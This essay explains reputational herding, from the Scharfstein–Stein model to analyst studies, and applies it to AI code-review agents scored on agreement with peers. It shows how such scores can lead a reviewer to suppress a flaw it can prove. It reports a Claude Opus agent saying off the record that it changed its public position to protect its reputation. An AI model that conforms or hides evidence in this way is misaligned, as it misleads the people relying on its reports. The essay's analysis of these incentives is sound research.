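# Reputational herding and conformity among AI agents that are evaluated against their peers

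## Why a group of AI agents may agree for the wrong reasons

Reputational herding means copying other people's choices, against one's own evidence, to look competent. In the best-known model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may mimic other managers and ignore what they privately know. The same concern applies to AI systems, because they now work in groups too and the people who run them often judge them against one another.

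Code review is a convenient example of the problem. Before a programmer's change goes into a product, someone else reads it for mistakes, and AI systems now do part of that reading. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the company's own system, in which a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks the candidates to weed out false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. The system flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the step at which a service checks who its users are. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the mistake.

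Suppose three reviewers look at that line, and two find nothing wrong while the third works through the code and finds the fault. Suppose also that the operator grades each reviewer on how often its verdict matches the other two, a rule that isn't in Anthropic's description. If the third reviewer can see that its peers have accepted the change, or can guess that they will, it loses two matches by rejecting the change and none by accepting it. The grade doesn't depend on whether users can still log in. If the third reviewer accepts, the record will show three acceptances, and the person who approves the change could reasonably take each one as that reviewer's own opinion.

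An *AI agent* is a language model that acts or answers on its own within a larger task, often alongside other models. The *evaluator* is the person, model, or automatic training rule that grades it. A *private signal* is evidence that one agent has and the others lack. Agents may have different files or tools, and even with identical inputs, one may follow a path through the code that another skips. Code-review agents miss many defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of such agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini detected 45.8% and 48.8% of high-severity defects, and only about a quarter of medium-severity ones, even when made to criticize their own attempts and try again. At rates like these, one reviewer can easily find a defect that its peers have missed.

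### What an independent report is worth

Suppose that each of three reviewers gives the right verdict 70% of the time, on sound and flawed changes alike, and that their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If two of the reviewers copy the one who votes first, the majority is right only when that reviewer is, which is 70% of the time, so the two extra reviews cost money without making the verdict more accurate.

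The harm to the evaluator's judgment is larger than those 8.4 points. For independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority with a lead of d votes is correct as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d). By this formula, when the three reviewers are independent, a two-to-one verdict is right 70% of the time and a unanimous one 92.7% of the time. Copiers are always unanimous but are still right only 70% of the time, so an evaluator who mistakes them for independent reviewers thinks the risk of error is about 7% when it is 30%. Visible dissent helps the evaluator judge that risk. Fourteen independent advisers of the same accuracy reach the right majority verdict 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six, and an evaluator who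 sees the split knows to be more careful.

This arithmetic is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem: the majority vote of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as their number grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions: voters choose between two options, all are equally competent and more often right than wrong, and none influences another.

Some designers try to protect that last condition. The procedure in *Adversarial Review* (2026) runs three code reviewers in parallel and shows none of them the others' output. Each must work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed one, then return a verdict, a confidence from 1 to 5 and its evidence. Another agent reads all three reviews and, where they conflict, is told to prefer the position backed by concrete evidence. A plain vote count has no such safeguard. *The Specification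 as Quality Gate* (2026), which surveys work on AI code review, describes a "popularity trap" in which selection by consensus discards correct minority solutions and amplifies errors that several models share.

### Four ways to reach the same verdict

All three reviewers may have accepted the change because it is fine and each had good evidence that it is. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call similar behavior among investors "spurious herding". For example, when interest rates rise, shares become less attractive and many people sell without following anyone. They regard this outcome as efficient, and there is no reason to judge it more harshly in software.

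Models often make the same mistake without observing each other, because their data or design is similar. This is called *shared error*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance, and more accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger overlap, with models that missed a question picking the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

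Correlated errors reduce a panel's number of effective votes. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. These judges did not debate one another, so their errors can overlap without copying.

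AI agents that review code can also agree because they make the same errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, one of which used 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug. Across the tasks, sampling one model three times and taking the majority vote gained almost nothing, because the samples erred on nearly the same cases. Openly available models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying judgment that produces the vote. Li and Hai also derive the error rate that remains no matter how many judges are added: Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation in underlying judgment and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6, even an unlimited number of reviewers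 would be wrong about 25% of the time, which is worse than a majority vote of three independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy.

Agents that do observe one another may copy for a good reason. In *statistical herding*, or an information cascade, an agent copies others because their choices are evidence that outweighs its own signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three people who choose in turn and see each other's choices but not each other's reasons. In a code review version of the example, each reviewer's signal is right 70% of the time, and sound changes are as common as flawed ones. Ann accepts the change, so Bob can infer that her evidence favored it. If his own evidence agrees, he accepts; if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol then sees two acceptances. Even if her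 evidence points to a flaw, the probability that the change is sound is still about 57%, so she accepts it if she cares only about being right. Everyone after her is in the same position and accepts regardless of their own evidence, so their choices add no information for later reviewers.

Carol's evidence in this story is weak. A signal that is right more than about 75% of the time would justify a rejection even after the same two acceptances. A reviewer that can point to the broken line has much better evidence than that, so statistical herding gives it no reason to keep quiet.

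An AI agent may gain from matching its peers, or from looking able to the evaluator, whether or not its verdict on the code is correct. A grade that rises with agreement rewards matching directly. Reputation rewards it indirectly, because an evaluator who cannot check the verdict treats agreement as a sign of ability, and the agent chooses accordingly. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, quote Keynes on the human case: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, classify reputational herding separately from cascades and exclude clustering that comes from a common outside cause. They also allow that concern for reputation can lead people to act differently from one another. Reputational herding is a possible explanation for agreement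 only when agents have an incentive to match or to look able. Good evidence, shared error and statistical herding are rival explanations.

Good evidence, a shared error, a cascade and a wish to conform are hard to tell apart, because all four can produce the same transcript. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The test rules out good evidence, but the votes could still have come from any of the other three. Bikhchandani and Sharma met the same difficulty in financial data. They concluded that any correlation among managers' trades that remained after allowing for public news could come from cascades, reputation or pay, and that nobody could tell which without knowing what the managers privately expected. Researchers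 who study AI agents are better placed to separate the causes, because they can rerun an agent with its peers' answers hidden, change the grading rule, or ask for a private answer.

### Where evaluators judge AI agents against their peers

In training, a developer can reward a model for giving the same answer as most of its own samples or most of a group of agents. When a panel of models grades other models' work by vote, the operator can easily rate each judge by its agreement with the rest.

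Some networks pay participants for agreeing with each other. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes a network that rewards validators, the participants who score other participants' work, for scores that agree with those of other validators, weighted by the stake each holds. On GenLayer, validators run AI models and decide by majority vote. According to an industry blog post, Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet*, the network's test version rewards validators who side with the majority and penalizes those who don't. GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem to support this voting method, but the theorem assumes that voters judge independently, and paying them to match the majority can undermine that independence.

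Another case is selection among competing agents, in which a person compares two chatbots' answers and the person's preference helps decide which system to train further or deploy.

Some agents write as if being judged this way makes them hold back what they alone know. In a simulated academic dispute in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), a Claude Opus agent stated off the record that it had changed its public position because further resistance would put its reputation at too much risk. The scenario had supplied those reputational stakes, though, so the agent may only have been playing its role.

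Theory does not settle whether competition makes agents conform, either. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must pick the informed one of two speakers, with chatbot comparison as its main application. In the model, competition can keep the informed speaker truthful if the judge favors the more extreme message when both speakers look equally credible. If the judge tosses a coin in those cases, the incentive to say what the judge already expects returns. Whether AI agents conform therefore depends largely on how the evaluator chooses, and on whether language models respond to being judged at all like fund managers do.

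## The Scharfstein–Stein model of copying to look competent

The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about whether the labor market thinks they are good at their job. Economists call this motive *career concerns*, meaning an interest in how able an evaluator will judge someone to be, as distinct from an interest in the result of the decision itself. This motive is enough to make a manager ignore useful evidence, and elementary probability can explain why.

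### Two managers and a market

Managers A and B consider the same investment. It makes money if the state of the world is high and loses money if the state is low, and a manager who declines earns nothing. Each manager is either smart or dumb, in the model's terms, and nobody knows which, including the manager. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment. A smart manager's signal is more often good in the high state than in the low one, while a dumb manager's signal is noise.

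Manager A chooses first. Manager B sees A's choice, but not the signal behind it, and then chooses. Everyone then learns how the investment turned out, or would have turned out had anyone made it, and the market revises its opinion of each manager based on both choices and the outcome. The managers care about that opinion and have no share in the profits.

One of the model's two remaining assumptions is that smart managers observe "a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, while dumb managers observe unrelated noise. Smart managers' signals are therefore correlated, even when they are wrong. For example, if a careful reading of a company's accounts suggests a profit, but an accident later wipes it out, every competent reader will have made the same mistake.

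The remaining assumption is that good signals are equally common among smart and dumb managers, so managers learn nothing about their own ability from the signal alone. Let α be the prior probability of the high state, before anyone sees a signal. Let p and q be the probabilities that a smart manager sees a good signal in the high state and in the low state, and z the probability that a dumb manager sees one in either state. The assumption is then z = αp + (1 − α)q. The main dispute about the model was over this assumption.

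### A worked example

Suppose the two states are equally likely and each manager is smart with probability 1/2. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two smart managers always see the same signal. A dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. If a manager's type is unknown, their signal is therefore right 65% of the time, the average of 80% and 50%. A manager's reputation is the market's probability that the manager is smart, and it starts at 0.5.

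A does best by following the signal. Suppose the signal is good and the market expects A to act on it. If A invests, A's reputation rises to 0.62 if the state is high and falls to 0.29 if it is low. A puts the probability of the high state at 65%, so investing gives an expected reputation of 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.50, compared with 0.40 for declining. By the same reasoning, A declines after a bad signal, so everyone can infer A's signal from A's choice.

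Now suppose A has declined and B has a good signal. The two signals are equally reliable as far as anyone can tell, so they cancel, and B thinks the two states are equally likely. Suppose also that the market assumes B's choice truthfully reflects B's signal.

If B invests alone, the market knows that the two signals differed and that the managers cannot both be smart. That leaves three possible pairs of types, all equally probable beforehand. If the state turns out high, the chance that A saw a bad signal and B a good one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if only B is smart, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if only A is smart, and 0.25 if both are dumb. B's reputation becomes 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.25) = 0.53. If the state is low, the 0.8 and the 0.2 swap, and B's reputation is 0.10/0.75 = 0.13.

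If B copies A and declines, it is again possible that both are smart. In the low state, where declining was correct, two smart managers would both see a bad signal 80% of the time. Adding 0.40 for the case in which only B is smart gives 1.20. The cases in which B is dumb total 0.65, so B's reputation is 1.20/1.85 = 0.65. In the high state, it is 0.30/0.65 = 0.46.

| What B does after A declines | State | B's reputation if smart signals are identical | B's reputation if all signals are independent |
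|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, and is right alone | High | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Invests, and is wrong alone | Low | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Declines, and is right with A | Low | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Declines, and is wrong with A | High | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Expected reputation from investing | Either | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Expected reputation from declining | Either | 0.56 | 0.45 |

When smart managers receive identical signals, B expects 0.33 from acting on the good signal and 0.56 from hiding it. So if B expected the market to assume honest reporting, B would not report honestly. Truth-telling therefore cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior and beliefs that nobody gains by leaving.

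### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein call this "sharing the blame". When both managers decline an investment that would have been profitable, B's reputation falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, because two smart managers misled by the same evidence would also have declined. A manager who fails alone has no such excuse, and his reputation falls to 0.13. Agreement also helps a manager's reputation after a success, because it is a sign that both managers are smart.

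In this example, a lone success still leaves B with a better reputation than a joint failure (0.53 against 0.46), so Keynes's remark about failing conventionally is not quite true. It becomes true when smart managers are less reliable. If their signals are right only 70% of the time, a lone success leaves B at 0.47 and a joint failure leaves B at 0.53. The two are equal at 75%. Below that level, even smart managers are wrong so often that the outcome is weaker evidence of ability than agreement with another manager.

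Since honesty fails as an equilibrium, the remaining equilibrium is for A to follow its signal and B to copy A regardless of B's own signal. The market understands this, so it learns nothing from B's choice and leaves B's reputation at 0.5. If B deviated and the market believed B was honestly following a good signal, B's expected reputation would be 0.33, so B copies A.

Copying does not raise B's expected reputation on average. Under honest reporting, B would expect 0.60 when the two signals agreed, which happens five times in eight, and 0.33 when they conflicted, which again averages to 0.50. B would therefore do just as well by promising in advance to report honestly. But B cannot keep that promise, because once B has a conflicting signal, reporting it would lower B's expected reputation to 0.33. In the end, copying improves nobody's reputation, and investors lose the information B had.

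Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability, which describes the equilibrium well. They also suggest that B's imitation gives A cover, which is harder to reconcile with the equations. If the market knows that B would have copied anyway, B's choice cannot change its opinion of A. The temptation to share blame prevents honest reporting, but once the market expects copying, copying no longer spreads the blame.

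The model is also less specific about imitation than its reputation suggests. The managers' choices affect their payoffs only through what the market infers, so the choices act as messages. Moreno de Barreda points out that B could equally well do the opposite of A every time, and the market would again learn nothing from B's choice. Scharfstein and Stein select copying because it is better for the investor. The incentives alone imply only that B's choice reveals no private information, though copying is the natural way for that to happen.

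Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that in a longer line of managers, everyone imitates the first. In the worked example, the whole line is then right 65% of the time, however long it is. If a long line of managers all acted on their own signals, the smart ones would all make the same choice and stand out from the coin-tossers, so anyone watching could follow them and be right 80% of the time.

### The dispute over correlated signals

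Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers' signals to be correlated, for the reason shown in the last column of the table. When all signals are independent given the state, B's reputation depends only on whether B was right, and B thinks both choices are equally likely to be right. Investing and declining both give B an expected reputation of 0.45, so B gains nothing by copying and may as well be honest.

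Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that copying requires correlated signals only under the model's assumption that managers learn nothing about their own ability from their signals. For given signal probabilities, that assumption holds at only one value of the prior, which is 1/2 when signals are equally reliable in both states. At any other prior, copying can arise with independent signals.

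Now suppose the prior probability of the high state is higher, at 0.6, while the average accuracy of a signal is still 0.65 and all signals are independent. A still acts on its signal. If A invests, the probability of the high state rises to 0.6 × 0.65/(0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35), or about 0.74. A bad signal for B would cancel A's good one and return the probability to 0.6, so B would still think that investing is more likely to turn out right. Investing would then give B an expected reputation of 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29, or about 0.48, compared with 0.42 for declining. A good signal would only strengthen the case for investing, so once A has invested, B invests whatever signal it sees.

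B copies A only when A makes the choice that the prior already favored. If A declines, the probability of the high state falls to about 0.45, which is close enough to even that B's own signal is decisive, and B reports it honestly.

Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish two ways A's choice affects B. First, it changes how probable each state is, and so which choice is likely to look right afterwards. This effect also drives statistical herding. Second, when smart agents' signals are correlated, A's choice changes how much reputation B earns in each state, which is the blame-sharing in the original model. Correlation therefore adds to the tendency to herd but is not necessary for it.

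Whether B's copying does any damage depends on the stakes. If the investment gains as much in the high state as it loses in the low one, a B who cared only about profit would also invest at 60%, so copying does no damage. If it instead gains 1 in the high state and loses 2 in the low one, A was right to invest on a good signal, since the expected profit at 74% is about 0.2. B has worse evidence and should decline, since the expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. A B who cares about reputation invests anyway, because the market grades managers on whether they were right, not on how much money a mistake cost.

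Concern for reputation can also occasionally help. With the prior at 1/2, independent signals and a gain slightly larger than the loss, a profit-minded B with a bad signal would follow A into the investment, and later managers would never learn what B saw. A B who cares about reputation faces the tie in the table and can honestly act on the signal, which gives later managers another piece of evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention in a footnote that the conflict of interest between managers and investors may improve the pooling of information.

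Moreno de Barreda's slides end with the question of whether this is still herding. It is a fair question, because the same incentive affects a manager who has no peers. In the symmetric version with independent signals, a manager reports honestly only if the prior lies between 1 minus the average accuracy and the average accuracy, here between 0.35 and 0.65. At a prior of 0.7, a lone manager with a bad signal still puts the high state at about 56% and invests, as the market already expected. When B copies A in the example with a prior of 0.6, A's choice has only moved the market's expectations out of the range where B would report honestly.

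In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this part of the theory in the laboratory. Their reporters wanted to look well informed to evaluators, who checked each report against the true state. Reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and also when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The experiment isolates the effect of evaluators' expectations and does not test the influence of a peer who has already chosen.

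The tie also disappears when managers have more than two possible signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen add a blank signal that carries no information about the state and is equally common among smart and dumb managers. They keep the prior at 1/2 and the signals independent, and they assume that A chooses either option with equal probability after a blank signal. If a fifth of all signals are blank and a smart manager's other signals are right 80% of the time, B follows A whatever B sees, even though managers still can't learn anything about their own ability from their signals. In a sequence of managers with independent signals, herding eventually begins at any prior, because a short run of matching choices is enough to push beliefs past the point at which managers benefit from honesty.

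When experts have more finely graded evidence, usually only some of the information is lost. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyze a single expert whom others judge by the report and the eventual outcome. The expert typically does not want to reveal the signal truthfully and can credibly convey only part of it.

Scharfstein and Stein published a two-page reply to the 2000 comment in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. The comment widened the conditions under which reputation can cause herding, so anyone applying the model no longer needs to show that able people make the same mistakes before expecting them to copy one another.

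### When B has proof

Correlation still matters in some settings, such as when A and B face separate, unrelated investments. B then learns nothing about its own prospects from A's choice, and could care about that choice only if their signals were correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen find this case unpersuasive because there is no obvious reason for signals about unrelated investments to be correlated.

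A more important case is when a manager sometimes has conclusive evidence. Such evidence prevents statistical herding, as in the code review, and also prevents reputational herding if signals are independent. A manager with proof that the state is low knows the investment will lose money, and does best not to invest.

When smart managers' signals are correlated, a manager may copy an investment despite having proof that it will fail. Suppose that smart managers receive conclusive evidence 30% of the time and dumb managers 20% of the time, that both receive weak hints otherwise, and that two smart managers always receive the same signal. Each manager is smart with probability 1/2. A has a favorable hint and invests. B has proof that the investment will fail. If the market expects B to decline only when B has such proof, declining gives B a reputation of 0.44. Investing gives B a reputation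 of 0.51, even though everyone will soon see the investment lose money.

The market in this calculation doubts B's ability, even though it accepts B's evidence, which the outcome confirms. B's proof shows that B and A saw different things, so they cannot both be smart, and proof is only slightly more common among smart managers than among dumb ones. By investing, B keeps open the possibility that both are smart and were misled by the same hint.

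In general, B hides the proof if (1 − r_S)θ_A > (1 − r_D)(r_S/r_D − 1)(1 − θ_A), where r_S and r_D are the chances that a smart and a dumb manager receive proof, and θ_A is A's reputation beforehand. In the example, the two sides are 0.35 and 0.20, so the condition holds. It is easier to satisfy when A has a better reputation or when smart and dumb managers differ less in ability. If smart managers had proof 60% of the time and dumb ones 10%, proof would be a strong sign of ability, and B would decline instead of hiding it.

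Copying others because they may be right differs most clearly from copying them to look able when an agent has strong evidence that the others are wrong. A code reviewer who can point to the broken line may still keep quiet if the reviewer's reputation depends on seeing what other able reviewers see.

### When reputation rewards standing out

The model assumes that managers know no more about their own ability than the market does. Managers who know more have a reason to set themselves apart, a point Ottaviani and Sørensen credit to Brett Trueman's 1994 work on analysts' forecasts.

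Suppose each manager also receives a private hint about their own ability, either promising or unpromising. In the worked example with identical smart signals, B still copies if a promising manager is smart with a probability below about 0.67. If the hint is more reliable than that, B no longer always copies. For instance, if promising managers are smart 80% of the time, a B who contradicts A and convinces the market of being promising has an expected reputation of 0.67, above the starting 0.5. With independent signals, the threshold is lower, about 0.55. Herding therefore requires correlated signals when this probability is between 0.55 and 0.67, and above 0.67 even correlated signals are not enough.

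Contradicting a predecessor then becomes a sign of confidence, and some unpromising managers fake that confidence by contradicting when they should have followed. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding." Suppose, as an extreme case, that managers know their own type for certain. Half are smart, smart managers are right 80% of the time, signals are independent, and the evidence so far, including A's choice, puts the probability of the high state at 70%. A dumb manager who wants to be right should always invest, because their own signal is worthless. In equilibrium, however, dumb managers decline about 36% of the time. If only smart managers ever declined, declining would prove that a manager was smart, and every dumb manager would want to do it.

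Dissent of this kind is no more informative than copying. A manager who breaks with the majority may have good evidence, or may have none and want to look well informed to the evaluator.

Contests push people apart more directly. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) compare career concerns with a contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the prize, and find that contestants' forecasts differ too much from one another. For example, ten forecasters predict whether the state will be high or low, all of them think high is 70% likely, and those who are right split a prize of 1. If nine say high, the tenth expects 0.07 from joining them and 0.30 from saying low. The incentive to switch disappears only when seven say high and three say low, so that each expects 0.10 and three of the ten predict a state they consider unlikely.

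Forecasters rewarded for accuracy move their forecasts toward what people already expect when an evaluator judges how likely each of them is to be competent, but away from it when the evaluator picks a single winner. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives and plain bias in one model and shows how to estimate the model from published forecasts.

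### Evidence from stock analysts

Most of the evidence on humans in this literature comes from security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage houses. Analysts are useful to study because their forecasts are public, their rivals cover the same companies, and their forecasts can later be checked against actual earnings.

Scharfstein and Stein's model depends on a penalty for being different on top of the penalty for being wrong. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) looked for such a penalty in analysts' careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. They also stayed closer to the consensus, issued forecasts later and revised them more often.

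The job losses are the stronger part of this evidence because statistical herding doesn't explain why employers would punish boldness at a given level of accuracy. It might explain why inexperienced analysts stay close to the consensus, since their experienced colleagues know more and following them would be sensible. That pattern also fits the model with private hints about ability, if analysts learn how good they are over their careers and become more willing to disagree.

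Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found a similar pattern in bold forecasts. Analysts were more likely to make them if they had been accurate before, worked for larger brokerages or had more experience, and less likely if they followed many industries. But all of these traits could affect how much an analyst knows as well as how secure the analyst feels, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of information.

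Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, used industry awards to separate them. An award suddenly raises an analyst's reputation, while runners-up of similar ability get no such rise. Yan compared how herding changed in the two groups and found results consistent with reputational herding. *Consequences of Winning*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the work, states more directly that analysts herd less after their reputation rises. It describes the motive as a wish "to avoid being uniquely wrong", even if that means being right less often.

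In Yan's model, a high reputation reduces herding in two ways. It limits the damage from a bad outcome, and it makes the analyst more confident in their own signal. Only the first effect depends on what other people think. An analyst who has just won an award may also disagree more because the award is evidence of their skill, which would be reasonable even if nobody else knew about it. Comparing winners with runners-up holds ability roughly constant, but it doesn't control for how much analysts believe in their own ability.

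Yan's other prediction is more useful for distinguishing the two kinds of herding. When experts' information is highly correlated, reputational herding should increase, since able people are expected to agree. Statistical herding should, if anything, weaken, because ten people who have read the same report provide little more evidence than one. AI models' errors overlap heavily, as the comparisons of judges and code reviewers showed, so they may easily meet this condition, whether or not they have anything like career concerns.

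A study of analysts' stock recommendations, reported by Emory Business, fits less well. It found that all-star analysts, lead analysts and others herded equally often. Both this result and Yan's could be correct, since the study compared groups of analysts and Yan compared changes around an award. But a strong effect of reputation should appear in both. The study also found that investors partly account for the copying. Share prices fell by an average of 4% after downgrades that moved away from the consensus and 2.4% after downgrades that moved toward it. They rose by an average of 2.15% after upgrades away from the consensus and 1.75% after upgrades toward it.

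Some data suggest the opposite of herding. Zitzewitz (2001) found that analysts in a large database of earnings forecasts exaggerated their differences from one another. *The strategy of professional forecasting*, the published version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's comparison, draws on this work. Of the paper's two theories, only the contest theory is consistent with this finding.

Employers may also reward analysts for departing from the consensus in only one direction. Hong and Kubik (2003) found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts had better careers, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus also did better. For analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten (helped sell to investors), job changes depended less on accuracy and more on optimism, so these analysts had reason to forecast above the consensus but not below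 it.

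## What changes when agreement itself is the score

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers in the labor market revise their opinion of a manager only after they see how the investment turned out, and they treat agreement with other managers only as evidence of ability. People who run AI agents often learn the outcome late or never, and some of them reward agreement itself. An *agreement score* is a grade or payment that rises when an agent's answer matches its peers' answers.

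Designers have an understandable reason to score agreement. In a discussion of paid voting, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, notes that nobody can really observe how much effort voters put into informing themselves. Some people have therefore suggested treating a vote with the majority as a sign that the voter is informed.

An evaluator who rewards agreement doesn't need to judge which agents are able or know the outcome. The agents can also conform without seeing each other's answers. Manager B could copy Manager A only after A had chosen, but a reviewer working alone can guess what its peers will say and give the same answer.

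### A flaw that most reviewers miss

Suppose that 10% of code changes are flawed. Each reviewer sees a real flaw 30% of the time and mistakenly sees one in 1% of sound changes, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 changes, a reviewer will see a flaw in 30 of the 100 flawed ones and 9 of the 900 sound ones. When a reviewer sees a flaw, there is a 77% chance that it is real (30 out of 39).

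Suppose this reviewer's peers all report truthfully. If the flaw is real, a given peer has a 30% chance of seeing it too. If it isn't, the peer has a 1% chance of reporting it anyway. The probability that the peer reports a flaw is therefore 0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.01, or about 0.23. So although the reviewer is 77% sure that the flaw is real, it should expect the peer to report nothing, also with a probability of about 77%.

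| After seeing an apparent flaw | Report it | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct verdict | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Chance of matching one peer | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Chance of matching the majority of five peers | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Expected reputation, if the evaluator later learns the truth | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The last row describes an evaluator like the one in the 1990 model. It assumes that half of all reviewers are able, spotting 50% of flaws and never raising a false alarm, while the other half spot 10% and raise false alarms 2% of the time. The average detection and false-alarm rates are still 30% and 1%. The evaluator starts with a 0.50 probability that a reviewer is able. This rises to 0.83 after a confirmed flaw, falls to 0.36 after a missed flaw and falls to zero after a false alarm. A reviewer who cares about the evaluator's opinion reports the flaw even after watching a peer accept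 the change, because it expects this probability to average 0.59 if it reports and 0.40 if it stays silent. An agreement score gives the reviewer a reason to stay silent on the same evidence.

An operator who can check some verdicts may reward a mixture of accuracy and agreement. Let w be the weight on agreement, q the probability that the flaw is real, and m the probability that the peer, or the majority of peers, also reports it. Reporting earns (1 − w)q + wm, and silence earns (1 − w)(1 − q) + w(1 − m). If the flaw is probably real but the peers will probably miss it, silence pays more once w exceeds (2q − 1)/(2(q − m)). That threshold is about 0.50 with one peer, so reporting and silence earn about the same when accuracy and agreement have equal weight. Against the majority of five peers it is 0.42, because a majority is less likely than a single peer to report a flaw that most reviewers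 miss.

Proof of the flaw raises the reviewer's q to 1, but a peer still has only a 30% chance of seeing it. The threshold therefore rises only to 0.71 with one peer and 0.60 with five. Above those levels, the reviewer does best to keep quiet, even though it can prove the flaw exists.

These figures assume honest peers. If the peers have already stopped reporting flaws, m is zero and the threshold for a reviewer without proof drops to 0.35. With one peer and a weight between 0.35 and 0.50, honest reporting and general silence are both stable, since no reviewer gains by being the only one to change. Lowering the weight from 0.55 to 0.45 is therefore not enough to make a silent panel start reporting flaws again.

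The operator might not notice when two honest reviewers go silent. Their rate of agreement rises from 94% to 100%, and each reviewer's accuracy falls only from 92% to 90%, because most changes were sound anyway. But the share of flaws they catch falls from 30% to zero.

Scoring reviewers only on agreement also gives them no reason to read the code. A reviewer that accepts everything without reading it matches an honest peer 96% of the time, compared with 94% for a reviewer that reads carefully and reports what it finds.

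### When the score does not punish honesty

The conflict disappears if reviewers are equally good at recognizing sound and flawed changes. Suppose both kinds are equally common and every reviewer is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who sees a flaw is 70% sure of it, and the probability that an honest peer agrees is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting the flaw is therefore the better choice for both accuracy and agreement.

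If each reviewer is equally accurate on flawed and sound changes, with accuracy a above one half, then m − 1/2 = (2a − 1)(q − 1/2), so the answer more likely to be right is also the one a peer is more likely to give, however rare flaws are. The conflict in the code-review case arises because reviewers falsely flag only 1% of sound changes but miss 70% of flawed ones, which makes silence the usual response even to a flawed change. With the other numbers unchanged, a detection rate above about 58% would end the conflict. The agents in *CR-Bench-v2* fell short of that rate even on high-severity defects, so the conflict may be common in practice.

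Showing agents their peers' answers can bring the conflict back. In the symmetric example, a reviewer who sees a flaw after watching a peer accept the change is exactly 50% sure the change is flawed, so any weight on agreement makes copying the better choice. In the code-review case, seeing one peer accept lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.29.

### Do capable models see the same things?

In the reputation model, managers can share blame only if able managers receive correlated signals. The closest evidence on AI comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the price's recent momentum, its volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how its trades responded to the price gap and removed that part.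 They then measured how closely the rest of the models' behavior moved together in each of the 21 pairs.

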